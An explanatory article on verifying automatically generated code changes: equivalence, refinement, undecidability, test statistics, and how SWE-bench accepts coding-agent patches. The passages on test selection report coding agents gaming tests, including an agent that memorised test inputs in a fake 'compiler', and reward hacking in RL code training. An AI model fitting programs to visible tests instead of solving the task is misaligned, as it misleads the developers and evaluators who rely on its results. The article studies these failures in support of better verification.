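# Verifying that an automatically generated code change is safe: static analysis, equivalence testing and their limits

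## What it means for a code change to preserve a program's behaviour

Change verification means checking, before a modified program replaces the one in use, that the change has not broken anything. Programmers have long done this by reading one another's changes and running tests. Programs now produce many of the changes themselves. Compilers rewrite code to make it faster, language models write patches and translate code between programming languages, and some software agents edit their own source. People cannot read all of this code, so they leave much of the decision to verifiers, which are automatic procedures that accept a proposed change, reject it, or leave it undecided. How far an acceptance can be trusted depends on what the verifier compared, even for a single line of code.

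### A one-line change to a ring buffer

A ring buffer is a block of memory with a fixed number of slots, n, which a program fills in order before starting again from the beginning. Suppose a monitoring program uses one to keep its n latest readings. It stores each reading in slot i, starting at i = 0, and then advances the index by the rule

i ← (i + 1) mod n

where mod gives the remainder after division by n. With n = 10 the index runs from 0 up to 9 and returns to 0. Division is a slow operation, so an optimiser, human or automatic, might replace the rule with

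i ← (i + 1) AND (n − 1)

where AND lines up two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only in the places where both have one. Programmers use this trick all the time. Howells and McKenney, in *Circular Buffers*, the Linux kernel's guide to the structure, describe AND as much quicker than division and use it in their sample code, for buffers whose size is a power of two.

Replacing (i + 1) mod n with (i + 1) AND (n − 1) preserves the buffer's behaviour only if its size, n, is a power of two. If n = 2ᵏ, then n − 1 in binary is a row of k ones, so AND keeps the lowest k digits of i + 1, which are the remainder. For any other n, the two rules disagree at least at the last slot, i = n − 1, where the old rule returns to 0 but n AND (n − 1) is not zero. With n = 10, the error appears much earlier. Since n − 1 is 9, or 1001 in binary, the index moves correctly from 0 to 1 but then returns to 0 instead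 of moving to 2, because 0010 AND 1001 is 0. The index keeps alternating between 0 and 1, so after ten readings the buffer holds only the ninth and tenth instead of all ten. If n is odd and greater than 1, the index never leaves slot 0. A test suite that tries only n = 8 and n = 16 would miss these errors.

The faulty program never writes outside its buffer, and this can be proved with an invariant. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the program can reach, or at a stated point each time execution passes it. Here, the invariant is that i lies between 0 and n − 1 whenever the program stores a reading. At the start i = 0, which is in range for every n of at least 1. If i is in range before a step, it is also in range afterwards, because the result of an AND with n − 1 has ones only where n − 1 has them, so it is at least 0 and at most n − 1. By mathematical induction,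 the condition holds after any number of steps, and the proof covers every such n without running the program. The new version is probably also faster, but it still loses data.

The step did not really need the assumption that i was already in range, though such steps usually do. LLVM, an open-source compiler for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages, has a rule that replaces (x + 1) mod n with a comparison that gives 0 if x + 1 equals n and x + 1 otherwise. With x = 25 and n = 10, this would give 26 instead of the correct remainder, 6, so the compiler applies the rule only when it can establish that x is less than n. The ring buffer's invariant is that same condition, and the comparison works for every n, so the optimiser could have removed the division without losing any readings.

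### Equivalence, refinement and what counts as observable

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same observable results on every permitted input. Applying this definition requires specifying which results are observable and which inputs are permitted. For example, the AND rule is equivalent to the division if the documentation permits only powers of two as sizes, but not if it permits n = 10.

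"Observable" is harder to define. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) counts outputs, exceptions, externally visible state, and timing or synchronisation behaviour. Under a strict reading, every successful optimisation would change behaviour because it changes timing, including the AND rule at n = 8, so a check on an optimisation has to treat running time separately. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) compares only effects that a client of the program can see. In one of its examples, a tool moves a few lines of a Java program into a new function. The original prints "ok", but the new version crashes because it looks up the first element of an empty array before entering the function. Nearly all the lines are the same, but they run in a different order, so a client sees an error instead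 of the original output.

Compilers work to a weaker standard than equivalence. LLVM replaces a remainder with an AND only when it can show that the divisor is a power of two or zero. Zero is allowed because, according to LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour, dividing by zero is undefined, so the compiler does not have to preserve any particular result. The developer reames (2022) gave the same reason when adding a similar rule to a later stage of the compiler in *[DAGCombine] fold (urem x, (lshr pow2, y))*, that either the divisor is a power of two or the program divides by zero and the case can be ignored. When the divisor is zero, the new code returns the dividend unchanged, whereas the old code could do anything.

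This relation is called refinement, and it holds when the old program already allowed every behaviour of the new one. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) require that, for every input, the new function's behaviours be a subset of the old function's. If the old function allows exactly one result for each input, refinement is the same as equivalence. Refinement works in only one direction, and *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases* states the rule for an optimiser, which may preserve or remove undefined behaviour but never add it. LLVM's manual gives an example that breaks this rule. A function takes a flag c and a number v, and returns 3 divided by v if c is true and 0 otherwise. If an optimiser makes the function divide before checking c, a call with c false and v = 0 divides by zero instead of returning 0.

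Equivalence and refinement both take the old program as the standard. A specification instead states explicitly what the program must do, for example "after k readings the buffer holds the latest k of them, or the latest n if k is larger". The division rule meets this specification for every n of at least 1, while the AND rule meets it in general only when n is a power of two. Few programs come with a specification. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to verify a program against an older version of itself. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as an assertion in the code, a reference program or a person. Here the older version is the oracle, so any bugs in it become part of the standard.

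Developers often relax the standard further in practice. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) describes a system that has a language model write specifications for an existing codebase. It does not require exact equivalence, only that the new code pass every test the old code passes. With the ring buffer's two tests, the faulty AND rule would meet this standard.

### Edits that are supposed to change something

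The ring-buffer edit was meant to change only the program's speed. Refactoring (reorganising code to make it easier to maintain), optimisation and porting (moving a program to another language or platform) also aim to preserve behaviour, so equivalence or refinement is the right thing to check for them. That check is not quite sufficient because, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out, leaving a program alone may preserve its behaviour but fail to perform the requested restructuring.

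Bug fixes and new features are meant to change one behaviour and preserve the rest. Suppose the AND rule has been in use for a year and a programmer restores the division. The two versions give different results for n = 10, which is what the programmer intended, but a verifier that required equivalence would reject the change.

Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, set out three relations for comparing an old version f₁ with a new version f₂, each looser than the one before:

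- Full equivalence: f₁ and f₂ terminate on the same inputs and give the same outputs everywhere, old bugs included.
- Partial equivalence: f₁ and f₂ agree on every input on which f₁ terminates.
- Conditional equivalence: f₁ and f₂ agree on every input on which f₁ already satisfied some chosen property φ. Elsewhere f₂ is free to differ.

If φ is the specification of the ring buffer, conditional equivalence requires the restored division to agree with the AND rule wherever the AND rule kept the right readings, which includes every power-of-two size. It does not constrain the other cases. A faulty repair that still lost readings in a ten-slot buffer, but different ones, could therefore satisfy the relation, so the altered behaviour needs a separate check against a specification or a new test. Charalambous and colleagues cite earlier work on major operating systems in which between 14.8% and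 24.4% of fixes issued after release were incorrect.

Their example is a function that should shrink a box by a fixed margin. The old version doesn't reduce the height, and the new one does. One caller of the function reads only the width. Comparing everything the function returns would flag the fix as a fault, but comparing only what this caller reads shows no change. To automate the narrower comparison, they use a language model to propose a contract, a short formal statement that the width shrinks by 2, with no claim about the height. A conventional verifier confirms that the old version satisfies the contract, then checks the new version against it. The first check rejects a wrong guess by the model, so nobody has to trust the model. The verdict holds for callers that read the width, and a caller that reads the height would need a separate verdict.

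### What a verifier can be asked, and how it can be wrong

Preserving behaviour is only one property people want from a code change. Four kinds of property recur, and the results for the AND rule with n = 10 differ between them.

| Property | Question about the ring buffer | Answer for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Does i stay between 0 and n − 1? | Yes |
| Behaviour | Does the buffer keep the same readings as before? | No |
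| Security | Does every write stay inside the buffer? | Yes |
| Cost | Is the new rule at least as fast? | Very probably |

Whether the program is secure depends heavily on which security property is checked. If the program didn't clear the memory before using it and sends all ten slots to another machine, eight of them contain data left over from an earlier use, possibly a password. The program leaks this data even though no write went out of bounds.

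A verifier can give three answers about any one property: correct, not correct (with an example), or a timeout. Boushehrinejad Moradi, Berger and colleagues (2022) list these in a talk on checking the machine code that LLVM produces. The example is useful because a programmer can replay it, and can check one like "n = 10, two steps from 0" by hand.

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it accepts a change that breaks the property being checked, and a false rejection when it rejects a change that keeps it. Using the tests with n = 8 and n = 16 to check equivalence for all sizes produces a false acceptance. A check of the index bounds also accepts the change, but correctly, because the indices do stay within bounds. That result doesn't show that the change is safe.

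A verifier is sound for a stated property if, given its assumptions, it never accepts a change that breaks the property. It is complete if it accepts every change that keeps the property. A verifier that rejects everything is trivially sound, and one that accepts everything is trivially complete, but no algorithm can be both sound and complete for the equivalence of arbitrary programs. LLVM's guard on the AND rule makes the typical compromise of giving up completeness to stay sound. If a program reads n from a configuration file that only ever contains 16 or 64, replacing the division would be harmless, but the compiler cannot establish this, so it keeps the division. Declining to answer also makes a verifier incomplete but leaves it sound, provided that the people running it treat a timeout as a rejection. If they let the change through instead, they may accept one that breaks the property.

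A sound method's guarantee holds only under its assumptions. Charalambous and colleagues prove their method sound only for inputs on which both versions terminate, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change that sends the new version into an endless loop. People who build bug-finding tools often use "sound" in the opposite sense. When Lopes and colleagues write that they "err on the side of soundness", they mean that their tool should raise no false alarms, and they accept that it will miss some bugs.

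### Static analysis, testing and proof

Static analysis derives facts about a program from its text, without running it. A simple analyser might track the range of values each variable can take. Given a rule that x AND m never exceeds m when m is not negative, it would confirm the ring buffer's bounds for every n at once. It needs less computation because it discards detail. It records that i lies between 0 and 9 but not which of those values occur, so it cannot detect the eight idle slots. Abstract interpretation is the systematic theory of such approximations. LLVM also performs static analysis each time it considers the replacement, when it looks for evidence that the divisor is a power of two.

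Testing runs the program on particular inputs and checks the results against an oracle. Using the old version on the same inputs as the oracle is called differential testing, and generating large numbers of inputs by machine is called fuzzing. One discrepancy refutes equivalence. A finite run without discrepancies is weaker evidence, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* stresses, and its strength depends on the choice of inputs. Only 11 of the sizes from 1 to 1,024 are powers of two, so random sizes would have exposed the error in the AND rule almost immediately, but it stayed hidden because a programmer favoured 8 and 16. The number of readings also matters. With n = 12 the index runs correctly through 0, 1, 2 and 3 before it returns to 0, so a test that stores only four readings and reads them back would pass.

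A proof establishes that a statement holds for every input it covers. The induction above was a proof by hand. To automate a proof of equivalence, a tool can build a third program that calls both versions on the same input and asserts that the results match, so that only one program has to be checked. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist, can then look for an n and an i in range on which the two index rules differ. It would find n = 3 and i = 0, where the division gives 1 and the AND gives 0. If n must be a power of two, no such values exist, and for 32-bit numbers the solver's result covers every case. Such results can be more reliable than human judgement. Charalambous and colleagues report that their checker exposed nine pairs of programs wrongly labelled as equivalent in EqBench, a published collection for testing such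 tools. A proof still depends on a trusted base, the components and assumptions that must be right for the result to be valid. For the ring buffer, that base includes the solver, the translation of the code into a formula, and the assumption that n is a power of two, which somebody has to enforce wherever the program creates a buffer.

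## Why neither tests nor a general algorithm can settle equivalence

An SMT solver can determine with certainty whether the ring buffer's two index rules agree for every 32-bit size. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, even if both programs always terminate, and the proof needs only two short functions.

### Two functions that no algorithm can compare

Let P be any program that takes no input. (If a program needs input, a programmer can write the input into its text.) For any whole number n, however large, define two functions:

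- f(n) returns 0.
- g(n) runs P for n steps, then returns 1 if P has halted and 0 if it has not.

Both functions always terminate, because g stops after n steps whatever P is doing. If P never halts, g returns 0 for every n, just as f does. If P halts at step s, g returns 1 for every n ≥ s, while f returns 0. So f and g are equivalent exactly when P never halts.

Suppose we had an equivalence decider, an algorithm that always answers correctly whether any two programs are equivalent. To find out whether P halts, we could write g with P inside it and give f and g to the decider. The answer "equivalent" would mean that P runs forever, and "not equivalent" would mean that it halts. This would solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

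Turing's argument, in modern terms, supposes that a halting decider H exists. A programmer could then write a program D that takes a program's text as input, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H reports that it halts and stopping if H reports that it does not. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports, so H is wrong about D. H therefore cannot exist, and neither can the equivalence decider.

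P can be an ordinary program, such as one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, states that there is no such number. A decider would settle the conjecture by comparing two functions of a few lines each.

Testing can prove that the two programs differ, but not that they are equivalent. If P halts at step s, testing n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually reach s and reveal the difference. If P never halts, every test passes, but a million passing tests show only that P does not halt within its first million steps. More generally, if two terminating programs differ, a search through their inputs will eventually find a difference. No procedure can confirm equivalence in every case where it holds, because running it alongside that search would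 decide equivalence, which no algorithm can do.

Equivalence is even harder to settle for programs that may not terminate. If the old version returns 7 on some input and the new version runs forever, a tester who waits for the new version never learns whether it is stuck or slow. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, classifies equivalence in this general setting as Π₂-complete, so even a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem could not decide it. For any program h, the proof uses a second program that runs h on its input and then returns 0. This second program is equivalent to "return 0" exactly when h terminates on every input.

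### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on the program's behaviour, meaning which inputs it returns a result for and what the results are. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. "Never returns a negative number" and "gives the same results as last week's version" are both non-trivial semantic properties.

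That second property shows that equivalence remains undecidable even for a verifier specialised in one old program. For any program P and any old program that returns a result on at least one input, we can write a new version that first runs P, ignores its result, and then does whatever the old program did. If P halts, the new version is equivalent to the old one. If P runs forever, the new version never returns anything, so it is not equivalent. An algorithm that could decide whether any new version is equivalent to this old program would therefore solve the halting problem.

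The theorem applies only to algorithms that must be right about every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that two particular programs are equivalent, as the induction for the ring buffer proved its bounds. It also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a division. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) gives program size and a limit on the number of steps as examples outside the theorem, since two programs with identical results can differ in size and in the number of steps they take. A property outside the theorem may still be undecidable. The paper cites an extension by Andrea Asperti that covers some properties combining a program's results with its use of time or memory.

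Rice's theorem also fails in some restricted languages. In a primitive recursive program, the number of iterations of every loop is fixed before the loop starts, so the program always terminates. Whether such a program returns 0 on input 0 is a non-trivial semantic property, but running the program once on that input decides it. Equivalence is still undecidable in this language because both f and g can be written in it. Matos treats the step-counting function inside g as primitive recursive.

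### What a run of passing tests shows

Since testing can only ever refute equivalence, the practical question is how likely a fault is to survive. Let e be the probability that one random test exposes the fault. If the tests are independent, the fault survives k of them with probability

(1 − e)ᵏ

A thousand random tests have a probability of 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, of missing a fault that affects one input in 10,000. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues use this example in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* to argue that benchmarks should require proofs. If a fault affects a fraction e of inputs, a tester needs about 3/e tests for a 95% chance of exposing it, because the probability that k tests all miss it, (1 − e)ᵏ, falls to 0.05 when k is close to 3/e.

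| Chance that one test exposes the fault | Chance that it survives 1,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.905 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ | almost 1 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row describes a function of one 64-bit number that goes wrong for a single value. At a billion tests a second, trying every value would take about 584 years. Random testing would need about 1,750 years for a 95% chance of finding the error, since it repeats some values before it reaches others. A function with two such inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible input combinations.

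The formula also gives an upper bound on the fault rate after k passing tests. With 95% confidence, the rate is below about 3/k, which is 0.3% for a thousand tests. This means that if the rate were 0.3% or more, at least 95% of thousand-test runs would have found a failure. It does not mean that the program has a 95% probability of being correct.

The value of e depends on both the program and how the tester chooses inputs. For the AND rule, e is about 0.99 with random buffer sizes from 1 to 1,024 and enough readings. With only sizes 8 and 16, e is zero, and repeating those tests would not help. A bound such as 3/k therefore applies to the inputs the program receives in use only if the tester drew the test inputs from the same distribution.

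### Using tests to choose among candidates

Coding systems often generate many candidate changes and keep one that passes the tests. This raises a different question, which is how many of the accepted candidates are wrong. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and q the probability that a wrong candidate passes. If every correct candidate passes, the wrong share among the accepted ones is

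(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

If p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, then out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are correct and 900 are wrong, and 45 of the wrong ones pass the tests. The verifier accepts those 45 along with the 100 correct ones, so 31% of the candidates it accepts are wrong, even though the tests catch 95% of the wrong ones. To bring that share down to 1%, the tests could let through only about one of the 900 wrong candidates.

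Generating more candidates doesn't solve this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability of ending up with a correct program when a system draws N independent candidates and picks at random among those that pass:

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the probability that a candidate is correct and passes the tests, and s is the probability that it passes at all. In the example, a = 0.1 and s = 0.145. One candidate gives a correct program 10% of the time and ten give one about 55% of the time, but the figure can't exceed a/s, or 69%, however many candidates are generated. The formula also covers tests that reject correct candidates. If the tests reject half of them, a drops to 0.05 and the share of accepted candidates that are wrong rises from 31% to 47%.

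The wrong share is higher on hard tasks because p is smaller. With q still at 0.05, it is 83% on a task where only 1% of candidates are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, where problems that needed more attempts before a program passed also produced more false acceptances. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation was free, and it was zero for weak models and high penalties.

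So far q has been fixed, which holds if candidates are independent draws from the same model. It can rise once a program's author sees the test results. An agent that learns which input failed can repair the underlying fault or add a special case for that input, and the test passes either way. The tests are then no longer a random sample of inputs, because the agent has fitted the program to them. At the extreme, a program that stores the expected answers in a table passes every visible test, so q is 1.

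In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found an agent that had done nearly this, writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and rerun tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the pass rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was between 43 and 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. In several settings the largest gaps grew as the search went on. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent scores well on a measure without doing the intended job. Some of the gap could equally come from honest work whose parts don't fit together. The motive makes no difference to the selection formula, since a wrong program passes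 in both cases.

Training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs a model's programs and adjusts the model to make rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward is for passing a test suite, wrong programs that pass also become more likely, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes. Random errors in the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a gap in a test suite rewards the same wrong program every time. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined two widely used sets of training tasks and found that between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong patch.

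The best controlled experiment on this, Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), found no such growth. Zhang trained copies of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on the same 250 Python tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred per task. With the original, weaker tests, false acceptances were as frequent in the first steps of training as at the end, 400 steps later. On new tasks, the two groups finished 0.2 percentage points apart. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, so Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes and that the model did not learn to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave similar results. The tasks were short exercises, and the model did not see and rerun the tests as the agents in SpecBench did, so the two findings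 are compatible.

Stronger models may also have a higher q without any training against the tests, because their mistakes are subtler. Iyengar measured q on HumanEval for 17 models, using a much larger test suite to identify the wrong programs. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. Stroebl and colleagues found more false acceptances from weaker models, but they measured the share of wrong programs among those that passed. That share can be lower for a stronger model, even with a higher q, because it writes fewer wrong programs. It is about 3% for a model that is right 90% of the time with q = 0.31, compared with about 12% for one that is right 10% of the time with q = 0.015.

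### The case for a few hundred random tests

All these calculations depend on how rare faults are. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, argue that most real defects, such as off-by-one errors, affect "a sizable slice of the input space". If a defect affects 5% of inputs, 100 random tests miss it with probability 0.006. If it affects 1%, 500 tests miss it with about the same probability. On this view, a fault that affects one input in 2⁶⁴ is of only theoretical interest, and a few hundred tests are enough.

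The method has no reference program to test against. It uses language models to generate up to 100 candidate programs and a set of test inputs, runs every program on every input, and groups the programs whose outputs all match. If the largest group is big enough, the method returns a program from it. Otherwise, it returns no answer. This assumes that correct programs will agree with one another, while programs with random mistakes will produce different outputs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems, the error rate among returned answers fell from about 65% to 2%. The method answered 36.8% of the tasks that have a single right output. At a stricter setting, it answered 15.6% of them and made no errors.

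These are large gains, but they are weaker evidence about rare faults. Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose the thresholds for the 2% and 0% error rates on the same tasks they report, so error rates could be higher on new tasks. The benchmark also measures correctness with a finite set of tests, so a program with a fault too rare for those tests to catch would count as correct. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also found that programs that miss the same constraint in a problem often produce the same outputs, and no number of extra inputs will separate programs that share a mistake.

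The argument works well for ordinary mistakes by an honest author, if the test inputs resemble those the program will receive. It fails for faults with rare triggers. For nearly a decade, the binary search in Java's standard library computed the midpoint of a range as (lo + hi) / 2, which overflows when lo + hi exceeds the largest 32-bit integer. That can happen only in arrays of more than about a billion elements, and, as Amrollahi and colleagues point out, nobody's test inputs were that large. Off-by-one errors can also be triggered rarely, if they matter only at one boundary value.

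Random testing also fails when the author is hostile. An attacker can hide a back door that responds only to one 64-bit value they choose, which puts the fault in the last row of the table above. Even hundreds of random tests would almost certainly miss it.

Poorly chosen inputs can miss even a common fault, as they did for the programmer who tried only 8 and 16. The formula assumes inputs drawn independently from a known distribution, but in this method a language model writes them. Inputs that a model picks to cover edge cases may expose known kinds of mistake faster than random ones would. But if the model overlooks a case when writing the program, it may also overlook it when writing the tests. Ravuri and Amarasinghe themselves list hidden edge cases among the method's limitations and suggest more systematic ways of generating tests.

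### Four ways round the theorem

A verifier can avoid the undecidability result by giving up something the proof depends on. There are four ways to do this in practice, and many tools combine them.

One option is to limit the inputs, since the proof depends on n being unlimited. If n is a 64-bit number, comparing f and g is a finite task, although checking the values one by one could take centuries. SMT solvers can often avoid this by reasoning about all the values together, as with the ring buffer's 32-bit sizes, but no known method is fast on every such problem. Programs with loops usually need a further limit, such as checking only the first ten rounds, which can miss a difference that first appears in the eleventh. If P halts at step 1,000, a check of f and g up to n = 100 finds no difference, and treating that as a proof of equivalence would be a false acceptance.

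Another is to restrict the language. Banning endless loops guarantees termination but, as f and g show, does not make equivalence decidable. Equivalence is decidable under a much tighter restriction, such as allowing only finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states and no other memory. To compare two of them, an algorithm starts both in their initial states and follows every possible next symbol, recording each pair of states they reach together. If one machine has a states and the other has b, there are at most a × b pairs, so the process ends. The machines are equivalent if no reachable pair has one machine accepting and the other rejecting. Few useful programs can be written in such a restricted language, so practical systems tend to use milder restrictions and check simpler properties than equivalence.

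A verifier can also support the full language and sometimes return "don't know". Cousot and colleagues define a verifier as an algorithm that always stops and returns either "true" or "don't know". Their version of Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, every sound verifier returns "don't know" for some program that has the property. No such verifier is the best possible, because anyone who proves a missed case by hand can add it as a special case, and the resulting verifier is still sound and accepts one more program. The theorem does not limit how rare the missed cases can become among the programs people write, so this approach can work well in practice.

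The remaining option is to ask whoever supplies the change to include a proof of equivalence. The verifier then only has to check each step of the proof instead of finding one itself. Suppose P is a loop that starts with x = 0, repeats x ← x + 2, and stops if x equals 7. Testing g on larger and larger n would never show that P runs forever. The invariant "x is even" proves it in two steps, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Someone still has to find the invariant. Cousot and colleagues prove that, when there are infinitely many possible assertions, no general method can turn a verifier that checks them into an equally powerful analyser that finds them.

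No sound proof system has a proof for every correct change. Suppose one such system could prove f and g equivalent whenever they are. A computer could then search through all the proofs in that system while also running P. Eventually, either it would find a proof that f and g are equivalent or P would halt, and this would solve the halting problem. So for every sound proof system, there is a program P that never halts, for which f and g are equivalent but the system cannot prove it.

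## Coding-agent patches accepted by a repository's tests

A coding agent is a language model that can search a codebase, edit files and run commands. Given a bug report, it returns a patch, a set of edits to the source code, which is usually accepted if it passes a test suite. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for such agents, works this way. Many agents' SWE-bench patches are public, so researchers have been able to examine both those that passed the tests and those that failed.

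### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the developers' fix or the tests that came with it. When the agent has finished, the benchmark runs two sets of tests on the patched code:

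- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix.

The benchmark accepts the patch only if every test in both sets passes. OpenAI takes passing the first set to show that the patch solves the issue, and passing the second to show that it hasn't broken unrelated code. But each set contains only a few examples, so a wrong patch can pass. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests used to accept it, whether or not it is correct.

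Most studies use either SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, or SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500. OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 to exclude vague issues and unfair tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three reviewing each one.

Automated repair tools produced wrong patches that passed the tests long before language models did. These tools searched through variants of a faulty program until one passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites a manual review of 84 plausible (test-passing) patches for Java bugs, of which only 11 were correct. It also cites a study in which most plausible patches amounted to deleting the functionality concerned. Repair researchers call this overfitting, because the patch fits the tests that guided the search and fails on other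 inputs. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that novice programmers' patches overfit too. SWE-bench hides its tests, so an agent can't keep revising a patch until it passes them, but weak tests can still accept a patch that is wrong for other reasons.

### Patches that behave differently from the developers' fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified from three systems dating from around the end of 2024: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed. One of these patches, for the web framework Django, encoded session data in a way that didn't work with the existing decoding function, and the test that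 exposed this was in a file that SWE-bench never ran.

A patch can also pass every existing test and still be wrong. To look for such patches, the researchers built PatchDiff, a form of differential testing that uses the developers' fix as the reference. It skips patches identical to the fix and takes the others through four steps:

1. Run the project's tests with each patch applied, and record the chain of function calls from each test to any function that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that belongs to the program, and not to the tests, becomes a target. Developers already test it directly, so they probably have expectations about what it does.
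2. Keep at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains.
3. For each target, give a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the relevant code, and ask for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The model writes ten test files per target and gets two rounds to repair tests that fail with both patches.
4. Run each promising test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

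PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), most of which had passed the full test suite.

| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the full test suite | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| Passed the full test suite | 215 | 594 | 809 |
| Total | 260 | 617 | 877 |

PatchDiff missed 23 of the 68 patches that the developers' tests showed to be wrong. Some of the 594 patches that passed both checks may therefore be wrong too.

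One of the faults it found was in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy's Point2D class represents points in the plane and should reject imaginary coordinates. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation turned off gave the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The code took the imaginary part of each coordinate, im(a), and raised the error if Python treated the result as true. With evaluation off, im(1) stays an expression instead of becoming 0, and Python treats that expression as true.

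The developers changed the condition so that SymPy raises the error only when it can establish that a coordinate's imaginary part is not zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both versions accept (1, 2), and both pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff produced a test that creates the point (i, 1) with evaluation off, where i is the imaginary unit. The developers' version raises the error, as it should, but CodeStory's version creates the invalid point.

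### From 22 wrong patches to an inflation figure

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Half of the incorrect patches broke something that used to work, as in SymPy, and six fixed the issue for only some inputs. Two of the correct patches differed from the developers' fix only on invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour.

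In the uncertain cases, the issue did not specify the correct behaviour. For example, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib reported a crash when saving a figure in Python's own file format. Both patches stop the crash. After reloading, the figure has its canvas (the object it is drawn on) with the developers' patch but not with CodeStory's. The user didn't mention the canvas in the issue, so neither the agent nor the reviewers could tell whether users need it.

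The researchers estimate that weak validation inflates the systems' scores by 6.2 percentage points in the study's headline figure, or 6.4 in the body of the paper. They extrapolated this from a sample in which 22 of 77 patches (28.6%) were incorrect. Applying that share to all 260 patches gives about 74 incorrect ones. Adding the 23 that only the full test suite caught gives 97, or about 11% of the 877 patches. The systems had solved 58.5% of the tasks on average, and 11% of that is 6.4 points.

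The result depends on how well the 77 patches represent the 260. The study gives a margin of error of 9.4 points for the sample, which puts the share of wrong patches between about 8% and 14%. The calculation also counts every uncertain patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. It also assumes that all 594 patches that passed both checks are correct. Wu and colleagues therefore use only the direct counts: 68 failures on the full test suite, 260 differences in behaviour, and the 22, 4 and 51 judgements. These counts require no assumptions about uninspected patches, though they don't give a single error rate.

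### Misread logs and missing tests

A benchmark can also accept a wrong patch because it parses its test results incorrectly. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in SWE-bench, based on patches by agents on the leaderboards of 15 December 2024. SWE-bench identifies passing tests by searching the printed log for their names. In Django's logs, an entry can span two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description followed by "ok" on the second. In one task, the benchmark recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a required test, so a failure of the real test could go unnoticed.

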